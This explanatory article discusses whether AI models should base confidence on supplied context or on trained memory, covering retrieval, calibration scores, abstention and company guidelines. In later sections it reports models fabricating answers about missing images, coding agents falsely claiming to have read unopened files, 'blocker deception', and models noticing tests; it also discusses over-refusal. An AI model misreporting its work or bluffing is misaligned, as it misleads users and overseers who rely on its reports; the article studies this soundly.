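# Tying an AI assistant's confidence to the evidence in its context rather than to its memory

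## What a model remembers and what it is shown

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The model can draw an answer from its weights or its context. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and what the model can state from them alone is its parametric memory. The context is all the text and images available to the model when it answers, including the conversation, uploaded files, tool results and passages fetched by a search. A family of proposals would tie the assistant's confidence to the context. The assistant would state a claim plainly if the context supports it and otherwise hedge or decline, even if it could readily answer from memory.

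### How facts get into the weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an incomplete sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over millions of sentences, to make the model more likely to choose a probable word. The model learns facts the same way it learns grammar. After training on many sentences about the capital of France, it has weights that favour "Paris".

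Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how small models learned from invented biographies, each giving a person's birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and city. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Progress then stalled while the circuits that link a name to the person's attributes formed. The length of this stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models started to recall facts about individual people only after it ended. They could do this even in sentences with unfamiliar wording, so the weights held the facts and not just strings of words.

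As soon as the models had learned facts about particular people, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. These models had about 44 million parameters and were trained on artificial text, so a commercial model may learn on a different schedule. Still, the finding suggests that misplaced confidence develops along with knowledge, and that more knowledge does not simply remove it.

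*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, from early in training onwards. According to *LMEnt* (2025), however, frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and which it later forgets. A model has a fair chance of learning a national chain's return window, which is repeated on thousands of pages, but very little chance of learning a corner shop's. If the chain changed its terms last spring, the old figure may appear in the training text far more often than the new one.

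Language models can memorize some of their training texts almost in full. Zucchet and colleagues' description of training as lossy compression and OpenAI's claim that models keep no copies of their training data are therefore too strong as general statements. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first *Harry Potter* novel so thoroughly that the opening few words were enough to extract nearly the entire text.

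### Why the source gets lost

Even when a model has learned a fact well, it usually has no record of which document the fact came from. Models are trained to predict the next word, and a page's address, author and date are often not part of the text they predict, so training doesn't link the fact to them. Text that names its own source, as a famous quotation often does, is an exception. If a fact appears on a hundred pages, training merges what the model learns from each. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) argues that models cite unreliably because standard training neglects attribution.

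References that language models supply from memory are unreliable. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They counted any existing paper as real, even if it was not the one removed. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and only 31.8% were correct in every field they checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it also declined 52.1% of the time.

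The pattern of errors fits lossy compression rather well. Across all 26 models, when a reference led to a real paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. Asking a model for a suitable reference, as in this test, is not quite the same as asking where it learned something, but a model with a dependable record of its sources would be unlikely to make these errors.

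Researchers have tried to train models to link facts to their sources. Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each document so that the model learned the fact and the label together, and got reasonable attribution on synthetic biographies. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real text from Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. Appending a title to each document worked poorly for facts that the model had to paraphrase or combine. Adding practice questions, some from title to fact and others from fact to title, raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. Another approach searches the training data without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. The tool needs the full training data, and a match shows where the wording occurs, which may not be where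 the model got the fact.

### How evidence gets into the context

An assistant that must cite its evidence therefore does best when that evidence is in its context. On the *Context windows* page of the Claude Platform Docs, Anthropic compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, every message, tool result, image and document, and the reply in progress. Many of Anthropic's current models have a context window of a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

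The usual way to bring in outside text is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words and converted each into a list of numbers, so that a question and the passages relevant to it would score as similar. For each question, the system picked the best-scoring passages, joined them to the question and generated an answer from the combination. The terms "parametric memory" for the model's weights and "non-parametric memory" for the index of passages come from this line of work. Developers can replace the index when the world changes, without retraining the model.

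Tools also add text to the model's context. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of factuality benchmarks from Google, including a test in which the model can call a search engine. The surrounding software runs the query and appends the results to the context. When a customer uploads a refund policy, that text enters the context too.

A model still uses its memory when it is given retrieved passages. In the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions on one standard test for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The two sources can even mix within a phrase, and a reader cannot tell which words came from which. When the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved passage strongly influenced the word "Sun", but after that no passage mattered more than the others, because the model's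 weights could complete the title by themselves.

### Supported is not the same as true

A claim is supported if a reader could confirm it from the context, whether or not it is true. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant, "How long do I have to return a jacket for a refund?" The shop now allows 30 days, but it allowed 60 until last year.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the context** | The current policy is in the context. The assistant answers "30 days". | Last year's policy is in the context. The assistant answers "60 days". |
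| **Not supported by the context** | No policy is in the context. The assistant answers "30 days" from memory, or by a lucky guess. | No policy is in the context. The assistant answers "60 days" from memory of old web pages. |

A customer who reads only the answer cannot tell which row it belongs to, because the answer doesn't show whether the context supports it. A rule that ties confidence to the context can, at least in principle, distinguish the rows, but the customer cares about the column, which is whether the answer is true. An assistant following this rule would be confident in the outdated 60 days in the top row and not in the correct 30 days in the bottom row. The rule's value depends on how often supported answers are true and unsupported ones false, which varies with the quality of the documents and the model's memory.

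In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same separation when they define sufficient evidence. A context is sufficient if it contains what one needs to give a plausible, definite answer, and one can check this without knowing the true answer. As they point out, a context can therefore be sufficient for a wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues test memory and faithfulness to a document separately, and models rank differently on the two tests. A model that scores poorly from memory can still write faithfully from a document. On questions answered from memory alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. When the models wrote from a supplied document, their scores were closer, at 69.0% and 62.1%.

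### Scoring confidence

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Checking this takes many answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. A common summary is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Here is the calculation for five made-up answers about the jacket.

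| Question | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the return window? | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| Who pays the return postage? | 0.8 | right (1) | 0.04 |
| Do sale items qualify? | 0.7 | wrong (0) | 0.49 |
| Does the customer need a receipt? | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| When will the money arrive? | 0.3 | wrong (0) | 0.09 |

The gaps add up to 0.79, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.158. Well over half of it comes from the one confident mistake about sale items. An assistant that answered "50%" every time would score 0.25.

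AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the table, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83 but worsens the Brier score to 0.26.

An assistant can be well calibrated even when its confidence doesn't depend on the evidence in its context, a failure that matters a great deal for these proposals. Suppose customers ask the jacket question 200 times, half of them with the policy in the context. The assistant is right 95 times out of 100 with the policy and 25 times out of 100 without it, but it states 60% confidence every time. Since it is right 120 times out of 200, or 60%, its calibration is perfect. Yet its confidence is 35 points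 too low with the policy and 35 points too high without it, and doesn't show whether the evidence made a difference.

The Brier score does register the fault: it is 0.24 for the flat 60%, against about 0.12 for an assistant that states 95% with the policy and 25% without. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, prove the general point. They split the squared error of a confidence into two parts. The first is the error in the average for each question, and the second is the error in how confidence moves between versions of the same question that come with different evidence. Giving every version the average success rate brings the first part to zero and leaves the second untouched. They therefore ask for confidence that also changes as the evidence changes the odds, which they call evidence-state calibration. (Their own Brier scores compare confidence with success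 rates over ten sampled answers, not with single outcomes, and so come out lower than ordinary ones. On that measure, using the true success rates, the flat 60% would score 0.12 and the better assistant zero.)

A model's confidence can also rise when added evidence barely improves its accuracy. Li and colleagues tested questions that need a chain of three facts, each in its own paragraph. Given the first two paragraphs, a model without their training estimated its chance of success at 71% but answered correctly about 6% of the time. Its confidence had risen with each added paragraph, although its success rate stayed near zero until the third was added.

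### Hedging, declining, asking and naming the source

Suppose the policy is missing from the context and the assistant remembers 30 days. It could hedge by saying, "Probably 30 days, but check with the shop." It could abstain by saying, "I don't have this shop's policy, so I can't tell you." It could ask the customer to paste in the policy. Or it could name its source by saying, "30 days, going by general knowledge and not by any document here."

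Researchers define abstention and hedging differently. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer but treat it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. They call it partial abstention when a model claims to be unable to answer and then offers a guess. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), "I am not sure" counts as abstention, as does pointing out a problem in the question. Cheng and colleagues report a "hedging rate" that is the share of questions the model did not attempt. Two papers can thus use the same word for different behaviour, so their percentages cannot be compared without checking how each team graded the replies.

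The term "hedging" is clearer when reserved for replies that still contain an answer. The customer-service assistant that hedges still commits to 30 days, which can be marked right or wrong. If it abstains, there is no answer to mark, and the customer leaves without a number. Asking for the policy is a kind of abstention after which the assistant may still be able to answer. Joren and colleagues include it in their ideal, in which a model that lacks enough information to answer correctly abstains, asks for more, or does both.

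An assistant can name its source without expressing any doubt. "According to the policy you uploaded, 30 days" is a confident answer that also tells the customer where to check it. Citation faithfulness is the separate question of whether the named document actually produced the answer. When the assistant answers from memory, it can seldom name a source more specific than "general knowledge". Topaz and colleagues found that a model pressed for a particular document will often supply one that does not exist.

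## The proposed rules and the case for each

Proposals to tie an assistant's confidence to its context appear in retrieval research, AI companies' guidelines for their models and forum posts, and no single paper or policy started the idea. They can be grouped into three rules. The context-only rule requires the assistant to answer from the sources in its context or decline. The combined rule lets it draw on both sources and memory, and requires it to decline when neither is good enough. The disclosure rule lets it answer from either but requires it to tell the reader which it used.

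### Where the rules disagree

*UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four cases by whether the model's memory and the supplied text each hold relevant information. In a conflict, both do but they point to different answers, and Kim and colleagues want the model to follow the text. In two other cases, only the memory or only the text has relevant information, and they want the model to use that source. In the last case, neither does, and they want the model to abstain. Here is how the three rules handle the jacket question in each case.

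| | Context-only rule | Combined rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflict:** the policy gives 30 days, the model remembers 60 | "30 days." | "30 days." | "Your policy gives 30 days, though I remember 60." |
| **Memory alone:** no policy, the model remembers 30 days | Declines | "30 days." | "30 days, from general knowledge." |
| **Context alone:** the policy gives 30 days, the model remembers nothing | "30 days." | "30 days." | "30 days, according to your policy." |
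| **Neither** | Declines | Declines | Declines |

The context-only and combined rules differ only when the assistant remembers an answer that no document covers, and most of the debate over which rule to use is about that case. The disclosure rule changes what the reader learns about an answer but doesn't determine which questions the assistant answers, so a developer can add it to the combined rule.

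### The context-only rule

This rule suits an assistant with a narrow job, such as answering questions about a shop's policies. Cheng and colleagues' document test works on the same principle, passing an answer only if the supplied document supports all of it. Kim and colleagues also cite recent studies of a similar rule, abstaining when the supplied text is irrelevant.

A developer can impose the rule on an existing model with an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks a developer's instructions above the default guidance on uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding document from Anthropic, lets businesses that build on Claude restrict it to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions. A shop could therefore tell either company's model to answer only from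 the policies the shop has uploaded.

The best argument for the rule is that other people can enforce it, since anyone with the documents can see whether the assistant complied, even without knowing the true answer. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, but they grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. They think such rules make most sense where errors have serious consequences. The rule also does little harm when the question is about something obscure, such as a corner shop's return window, because most of the answers it rules out would have been wrong.

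Elsewhere the cost can be large, because the assistant withholds correct answers along with wrong ones. A strict version of the rule is also impossible to follow. Suppose the policy reads "Outerwear: 30 days from purchase" and a customer who bought a jacket on 3 March asks for the deadline. To answer "2 April", the assistant has to know that a jacket is outerwear and that March has 31 days, and the policy contains neither fact. Defenders can reply that the rule should cover only claims that a reader couldn't work out from the document using ordinary knowledge. This is reasonable, but "ordinary knowledge" now has to be defined, and a medical assistant's readers may be doctors or patients. (Some researchers would go further and keep facts out of the weights during pretraining, so that the model has less to fall back on.)

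Askell and colleagues raise a different worry about training a model to follow narrow rules. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about helping. Extending their conjecture to another rule, a model trained to decline whenever it lacked a document might come to see itself the same way. The worry applies less to a shop that gives the instruction for its own service without changing the model's training.

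### The combined rule

Joren and colleagues, in their Google study of sufficient evidence, hold that retrieval should add to what a model knows rather than be its only source. The case for this is clearest when a passage supplies only part of an answer. For example, a customer who wants to return a jacket might upload a receipt that shows it came from a national chain but doesn't mention returns. A model that remembers the chain's policy can combine the two and answer. Under the context-only rule, it would have to decline, even though the customer had given it everything it needed.

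Kim and colleagues offer the most explicit version of the rule, and their experiment shows what it takes to apply it. To establish what each model remembered, they first asked it every question ten times with no supporting text. They counted a fact as known if at least seven answers were correct and as unknown if none were. They then paired the questions with four kinds of text: the original passage, an altered passage with a different answer, a random passage, and a passage that a search engine ranked highly although it lacked the answer. The last kind is the most realistic way to mislead a model, since the passage looks relevant.

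A working assistant has no answer key, so it can't sort its own memories this way. This is the main practical objection to the combined rule, which is supposed to manage overconfidence in memory but relies on the assistant to judge whether its memory is reliable. The experiment also makes that judgement look easier than it is, because Kim and colleagues excluded from the four cases any question that a model got right one to six times out of ten. An assistant would most need to hedge on these half-known facts.

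They also scored the models on the full set of questions, with a measure that rewards correct answers and penalizes both mistakes and excessive caution. If *A* is the share of questions the model answers, *C* the share it answers correctly, and *T* the share on which it is either correct or abstains, the reliability score is *A* × *T* + (1 − *A*) × *C*. Here are the scores for three imaginary assistants, each asked 100 questions.

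| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Declines 30 doubtful questions | 55 | 15 | 30 | 0.76 |
| Declines all but the 20 easiest | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0.36 |

The second assistant gave up five correct answers to avoid 25 wrong ones, and its score rose. The last assistant made no mistakes but scored worst. How many correct answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one depends on how much harm the wrong one would do, and no single formula fits every use.

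There is some evidence that models can learn the combined rule. Kim and colleagues trained one set of models on examples of all four cases, with "unknown" as the target when neither source was relevant. Averaged over seven sets of questions, these models matched the expected behaviour best. Models trained for conflicts and irrelevant passages, but not for abstention, came second. Methods that covered fewer cases often did little or no better than plain answering. The best models were expected to do well, since they were trained on the same four behaviours the test measured, and all the models were small, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Still, the models had not trained on five of the seven question sets, so they had learned more than the style of particular questions.

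The treatment of conflicts is harder to defend. Kim and colleagues prefer the supplied text because it is generally more current and more specific to the task, and they assume that all of it is factually correct. Their altered passages break that assumption, because they created conflicts by having a language model invent an alternative answer and put it into the passage. One of their examples asks which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme. The original passage names *Mahogany*, the altered one names *Topaz*, and a model that remembers *Mahogany* is supposed to answer *Topaz*. This is a good test of whether the model reads its context, because nothing in its memory would produce *Topaz*. But it also rewards the model for replacing a true answer with a false one, and an assistant that works with real documents needs some way to doubt them.

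### The disclosure rule

The disclosure rule leaves the choice between sources to the reader. Neeman and colleagues came close to this rule in a 2023 study, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which they trained models to give the answer from memory and the answer from the context side by side. A customer who sees "30 days in your policy, 60 from memory" may know, as the assistant doesn't, that the shop changed its terms last year. Under either of the other rules, the customer would never learn that the sources disagreed. The disclosure rule also keeps the correct answers from memory that the context-only rule discards.

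OpenAI's guidelines contain an example of such disclosure. A user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello". (A hash is a fixed string of characters computed from a text.) Models can't easily compute a hash without a tool, but this one appears in many programming tutorials. OpenAI accepts the correct string on its own, and equally accepts a reply that recommends a dedicated tool, mentions that the hash is widespread on the web and gives it as something the model recalls. It finds minor fault with "If I remember correctly" followed by the same string. An answer may therefore name memory as its source, but casting doubt on a correct memory counts slightly against it.

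The difficulty is that the assistant has to know where its answer came from. Lewis and colleagues' system drew on both its context and its memory within a single book title, and whether models can report their sources accurately is a separate research question. A more modest rule avoids part of this problem by asking only for statements about the context, such as "None of your documents covers this." A person or a second program can verify that statement by reading the documents, whereas the reader has to trust "I remembered this" because it describes what happened inside the model. A developer who wants dependable labels should therefore use the more modest rule.

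Under a proposal from forum discussions, the assistant answers quickly from memory and then, as a second step, gives sources the reader can check. People who want a rough idea get it at once, and people with more at stake can wait for the evidence. The danger is post-rationalization, in which the assistant settles on an answer and then attaches a source that happens to support it. This may not matter much to a customer who wants to know whether "30 days" is true, provided the attached page is the shop's current policy, but it matters a great deal if the search skips a page that contradicts the answer. The second step is therefore worth having only if the assistant also looks for contrary evidence and corrects its first answer when it finds some.

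People accept a lot of what they know on someone's word, and a customer rarely asks a clerk to produce the written policy, so one might ask why an assistant's memory should need a source. Whether a model's text counts as testimony in this sense is disputed. If a track record is enough, a model that is right 95 times in 100 deserves as much belief as a clerk with the same record. If testimony needs a speaker who learned the fact and is accountable for it, a model's memory doesn't qualify, because it has no single speaker behind it. The track-record view seems right, but it helps the customer less than it appears to, because track records exist for broad types of question and a customer asking about one shop seldom knows how well the model does on similar shops. A quoted policy avoids this problem because the shop itself is accountable for it.

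### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In their guidance on uncertainty, both companies ask for confidence that matches how likely the model is to be right, but neither requires a claim to have support in the context.

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* offers a rule of thumb that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. The greater the doubt and the higher the stakes, the clearer the warning should be. The *Model Spec* ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking depends only on whether the answer is true and how firmly the assistant states it. Supporting evidence matters only as a means of getting the answer right, which is why OpenAI also wants the assistant to use tools to improve its confidence.

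On the jacket question, this ranking doesn't always favour the same rule. When no policy is available, the combined rule can produce the best outcome if the assistant correctly remembers 30 days, but the worst if it wrongly remembers 60. The context-only rule has the assistant decline in both cases, which is the middle outcome. Over many questions, the better rule depends on how accurate the assistant's memory is and how confident it must be before it answers.

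OpenAI has since revised the text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A premise is something the question takes for granted, so the first change concerns the user's claims more than the assistant's. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026. One of them is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This value also concerns what the model knows rather than whether it has been given a document.

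The October revision adds a subsection titled "consider context carefully", but it covers how past conversations and other cues should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the document.

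Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and still had it on its website in late November. On honesty, Askell and colleagues want Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even when this means disagreeing with official bodies. They don't limit "evidence" to what is in the context. They also want Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

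The words "or less" count against using the context-only rule everywhere. An assistant that is sure of the capital of France but won't name it because no document in its context does conveys less confidence than it has. Askell and colleagues also reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and don't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. They consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. A shop can still instruct Claude to stick to the shop's policies within its own service.

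### Can a reader check the answer?

The central argument for relying on the context is that a reader can check it. If the policy is in the conversation, the customer can open it and find the line about returns. If "30 days" came from the assistant's memory, the customer has no source to open, and asking again only draws on the same memory.

Readers can't check an assistant's memory, but they can often check the claim itself, so this argument is weaker than it seems. Anyone can run the MD5 command on "hello" and compare the result, or look up the capital of France. A source in the context mainly saves readers effort by showing them where to look. It saves the most effort for facts that are hard to find independently, such as the terms of a private contract or the contents of a patient's file, and almost none for facts that any encyclopedia would confirm.

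Well-established facts therefore don't need a source, and insisting on one can do harm. A model has seen the capital of France named on many pages, which together are stronger evidence than a single retrieved page. But outdated facts, such as the national chain's old return window, can also be repeated often. An assistant that answers from memory therefore has to consider both how well it knows a fact and whether the fact could have changed since its training. In OpenAI's examples, the model can give the hash of "hello" from memory because it will never change, but should search the web for the population of Paraguay because the figure it remembers is probably out of date.

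The Paraguay example also shows that a cited figure can still be wrong. The answer that OpenAI approves gives about 6.97 million people in January 2025, from the website Worldometer, which bases its figure on United Nations data. The answer it rejects gives about 6.11 million, from the 2022 census. The gap of some 860,000 people, or 14%, is far too large to come from two or three years of ordinary growth. The two figures must imply different populations for 2022, so at least one is well off, and the newer one may not be more accurate. A reader who follows the link to Worldometer can confirm that the assistant copied the number correctly, but not that the number is right.

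Even so, the named sources expose the problem. Only a reader who knows that one figure comes from a census and the other from an estimate can ask whether that explains the difference. This supports a narrower version of the central argument, that a source makes a mistake easier to find for readers who check. That is a good reason to require a source for a return policy, a dosage or a contract term, where the facts are specific, liable to change and harmful to get wrong, but not to withhold common knowledge such as the capital of France.

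## Judging whether the evidence at hand is enough

Whichever rule an assistant follows, it has to judge what its context contains. This should be easiest when the evidence is missing altogether. Suppose the customer with the jacket writes "see the attached policy", but the upload failed. The assistant only needs to notice that the policy isn't there and tell the customer.

### Missing files, images and tool results

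Models have often failed to judge whether they have enough evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that used questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv benchmark without the images. OpenAI classed 87% of responses from its reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from its next model, GPT-5 Thinking. In effect, o3 was answering questions about charts it had never received. When OpenAI broke a browsing tool that the model needed, the figures were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 Thinking.

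According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that a grader approves, can teach the model to bluff. If the grader sometimes accepts a plausible invention, inventing an answer brings more reward than admitting to having none. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks that it couldn't complete because tools were disabled or inputs were missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. The tests closely resemble this training, so they may make the improvement look broader than it is. On AbstentionBench, a more varied collection of questions, GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of the unanswerable questions, a modest increase from o3's 44%.

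Later models did worse on missing images. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. It counts how often a model attempts an answer when the images are missing, so these rates may not be comparable with the earlier 9%.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
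| Browsing tool returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Sample of real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts that dictate the form of the answer, for example by asking for only an integer. Such an instruction leaves no room to say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 usually followed it and made up a number. But GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about a third of the time whether the format was strict or lenient, so a strict format doesn't force a model to invent something. The format also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 still answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. A developer who needs a bare number from an assistant should at least specify what it should output when it has no number to give.

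In real conversations, GPT-5.2's rate for all kinds of deception, including false reports about tools, was 1.6% (last row of the table). Images seldom go missing, so most users will rarely encounter this failure, but a user whose image is missing has a good chance of getting an invented answer.

Such an answer may even be right. The Decoder reports on a study of what the researchers call the "mirage effect", in which a model answers a visual question without an image. Without an image, GPT-5.1 scored higher when it wasn't told that one was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. Evidently, a question's wording can give away much of the answer. A high score on a visual benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model used the images, and according to the study, neither does the model's written reasoning.

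Sometimes the evidence is available but the model never looks at it. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 leading coding agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some assigned files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. That means a little over half of all runs ended in a misleading report. These runs missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

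A related problem is that OpenAI's newest models sometimes fail to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests in November 2026, but left out such obstacles more often in two of them. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "blocker deception" and also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was in a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects test results to become more misleading for this sort of reason. The true rate of omissions in ordinary work could therefore be higher than the tests suggest.

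Developers can have software make much of this judgement instead of the model. The software that handles uploads and tool calls records which ones succeeded, so it can insert "upload failed" into the context or compare the files an agent opened with the files it was supposed to open. The model still has to act on the notice, and o3's results with broken tools suggest that some models won't. Software is also far less reliable at checking whether a file contains enough to answer the question than at checking whether the file is missing.

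### Labelling a context as sufficient

Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a rater for that harder task. It received a question, its context, instructions and one worked example, and labelled the context as sufficient or insufficient. Its prompt included neither the correct answer nor any other model's response, so an assistant could use the same method on live questions.

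The label depends on what the text establishes. A passage that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that all of her children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. A context that contradicts itself counts as insufficient unless it also gives the reader a way to resolve the conflict.

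Joren and colleagues checked the rater against 115 hand-labelled examples. They made the examples difficult, often by including text that was closely related to the question but didn't answer it. The rater agreed with their labels 93% of the time, which by their figures works out to eight mistakes, four false positives and four false negatives. With so few examples, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text was 81% accurate, and that method requires knowing the answer in advance.

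The rater judged the evidence inadequate for many standard test questions. Each question in the MuSiQue set requires several facts from Wikipedia, and the set's creators supply the passages. Even so, the rater found the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions in the study.

The best models in the study still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Memory explains some of this, but correct answers remained even after Joren and colleagues set aside the questions that a model could answer without context. To answer the remaining questions correctly, the model apparently needed both the text and its memory. An assistant would likewise need both to help the customer whose receipt names a national chain but doesn't mention returns. An assistant that declined whenever the rater called the context insufficient would have withheld correct answers to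 at least a third of the questions with insufficient context.

Checking whether the context was sufficient would have prevented many errors, because the models seldom abstained on their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The smaller models Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often erred or abstained even with sufficient context. Retrieved text raised the overall share of correct answers, but it also made the models less likely to abstain. An inadequate passage can therefore lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know." All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

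Neither the sufficiency label nor the model's confidence is a good enough guide alone, so Joren and colleagues gave both to a small separate model that decided whether the main model should answer. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain is modest, but the method works with commercial models whose weights a developer can't change. They also trained models directly on the sufficiency labels, with less success. Mistral 3 then abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

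### How far confidence should move

A label with two values treats a context that has almost everything the same as one that has almost nothing. Bayesian probability theory offers a finer standard, under which each piece of evidence should shift confidence according to how well it distinguishes between the possible answers. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that the shop allows 30 days or some other period, so the odds are 1 to 1. It then finds a page that gives 30 days, and such a page is nine times as likely to exist if 30 days is correct as if it is not. The odds become 9 to 1, and confidence rises from 50% to 90%. A page about the shop's opening hours is equally likely either way, so finding that page instead should leave confidence at 50%.

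*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests language models against this standard. It gave the models evidence of varying relevance and reliability and measured their confidence by asking them, by reading the probabilities of their words and by sampling repeated answers. Their confidence rose as the theory requires when the evidence was true and relevant. The models departed from the theory with other kinds of evidence, and strong evidence could make them highly confident without making them accurate.

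One remedy is to train a model to predict whether it will succeed. In *Language models (mostly) know what they know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before answering, the chance that they knew the answer. Their estimates rose when the context included relevant source material, but were less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

### Training on many states of the same evidence

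Li and colleagues take this idea further with SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation). They define an evidence state as a question plus the evidence the model has at that moment, and measure the state's sufficiency by how often the model answers correctly from it. The same passage may therefore be enough for one model but not for another that memorized less in training.

The method first creates several evidence states for each question. For a medical case, every state includes the patient's history, and the states add different combinations of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. For a MuSiQue question, the states contain none, some or all of the three paragraphs needed to answer it. One such question is who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, the next names Ali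 as the convert, and the last gives the answer, Abu Musa Ashaari. Li and colleagues fill any gaps with related but unhelpful paragraphs, so that every state except the bare question has three and the model can't judge sufficiency from the length of the text.

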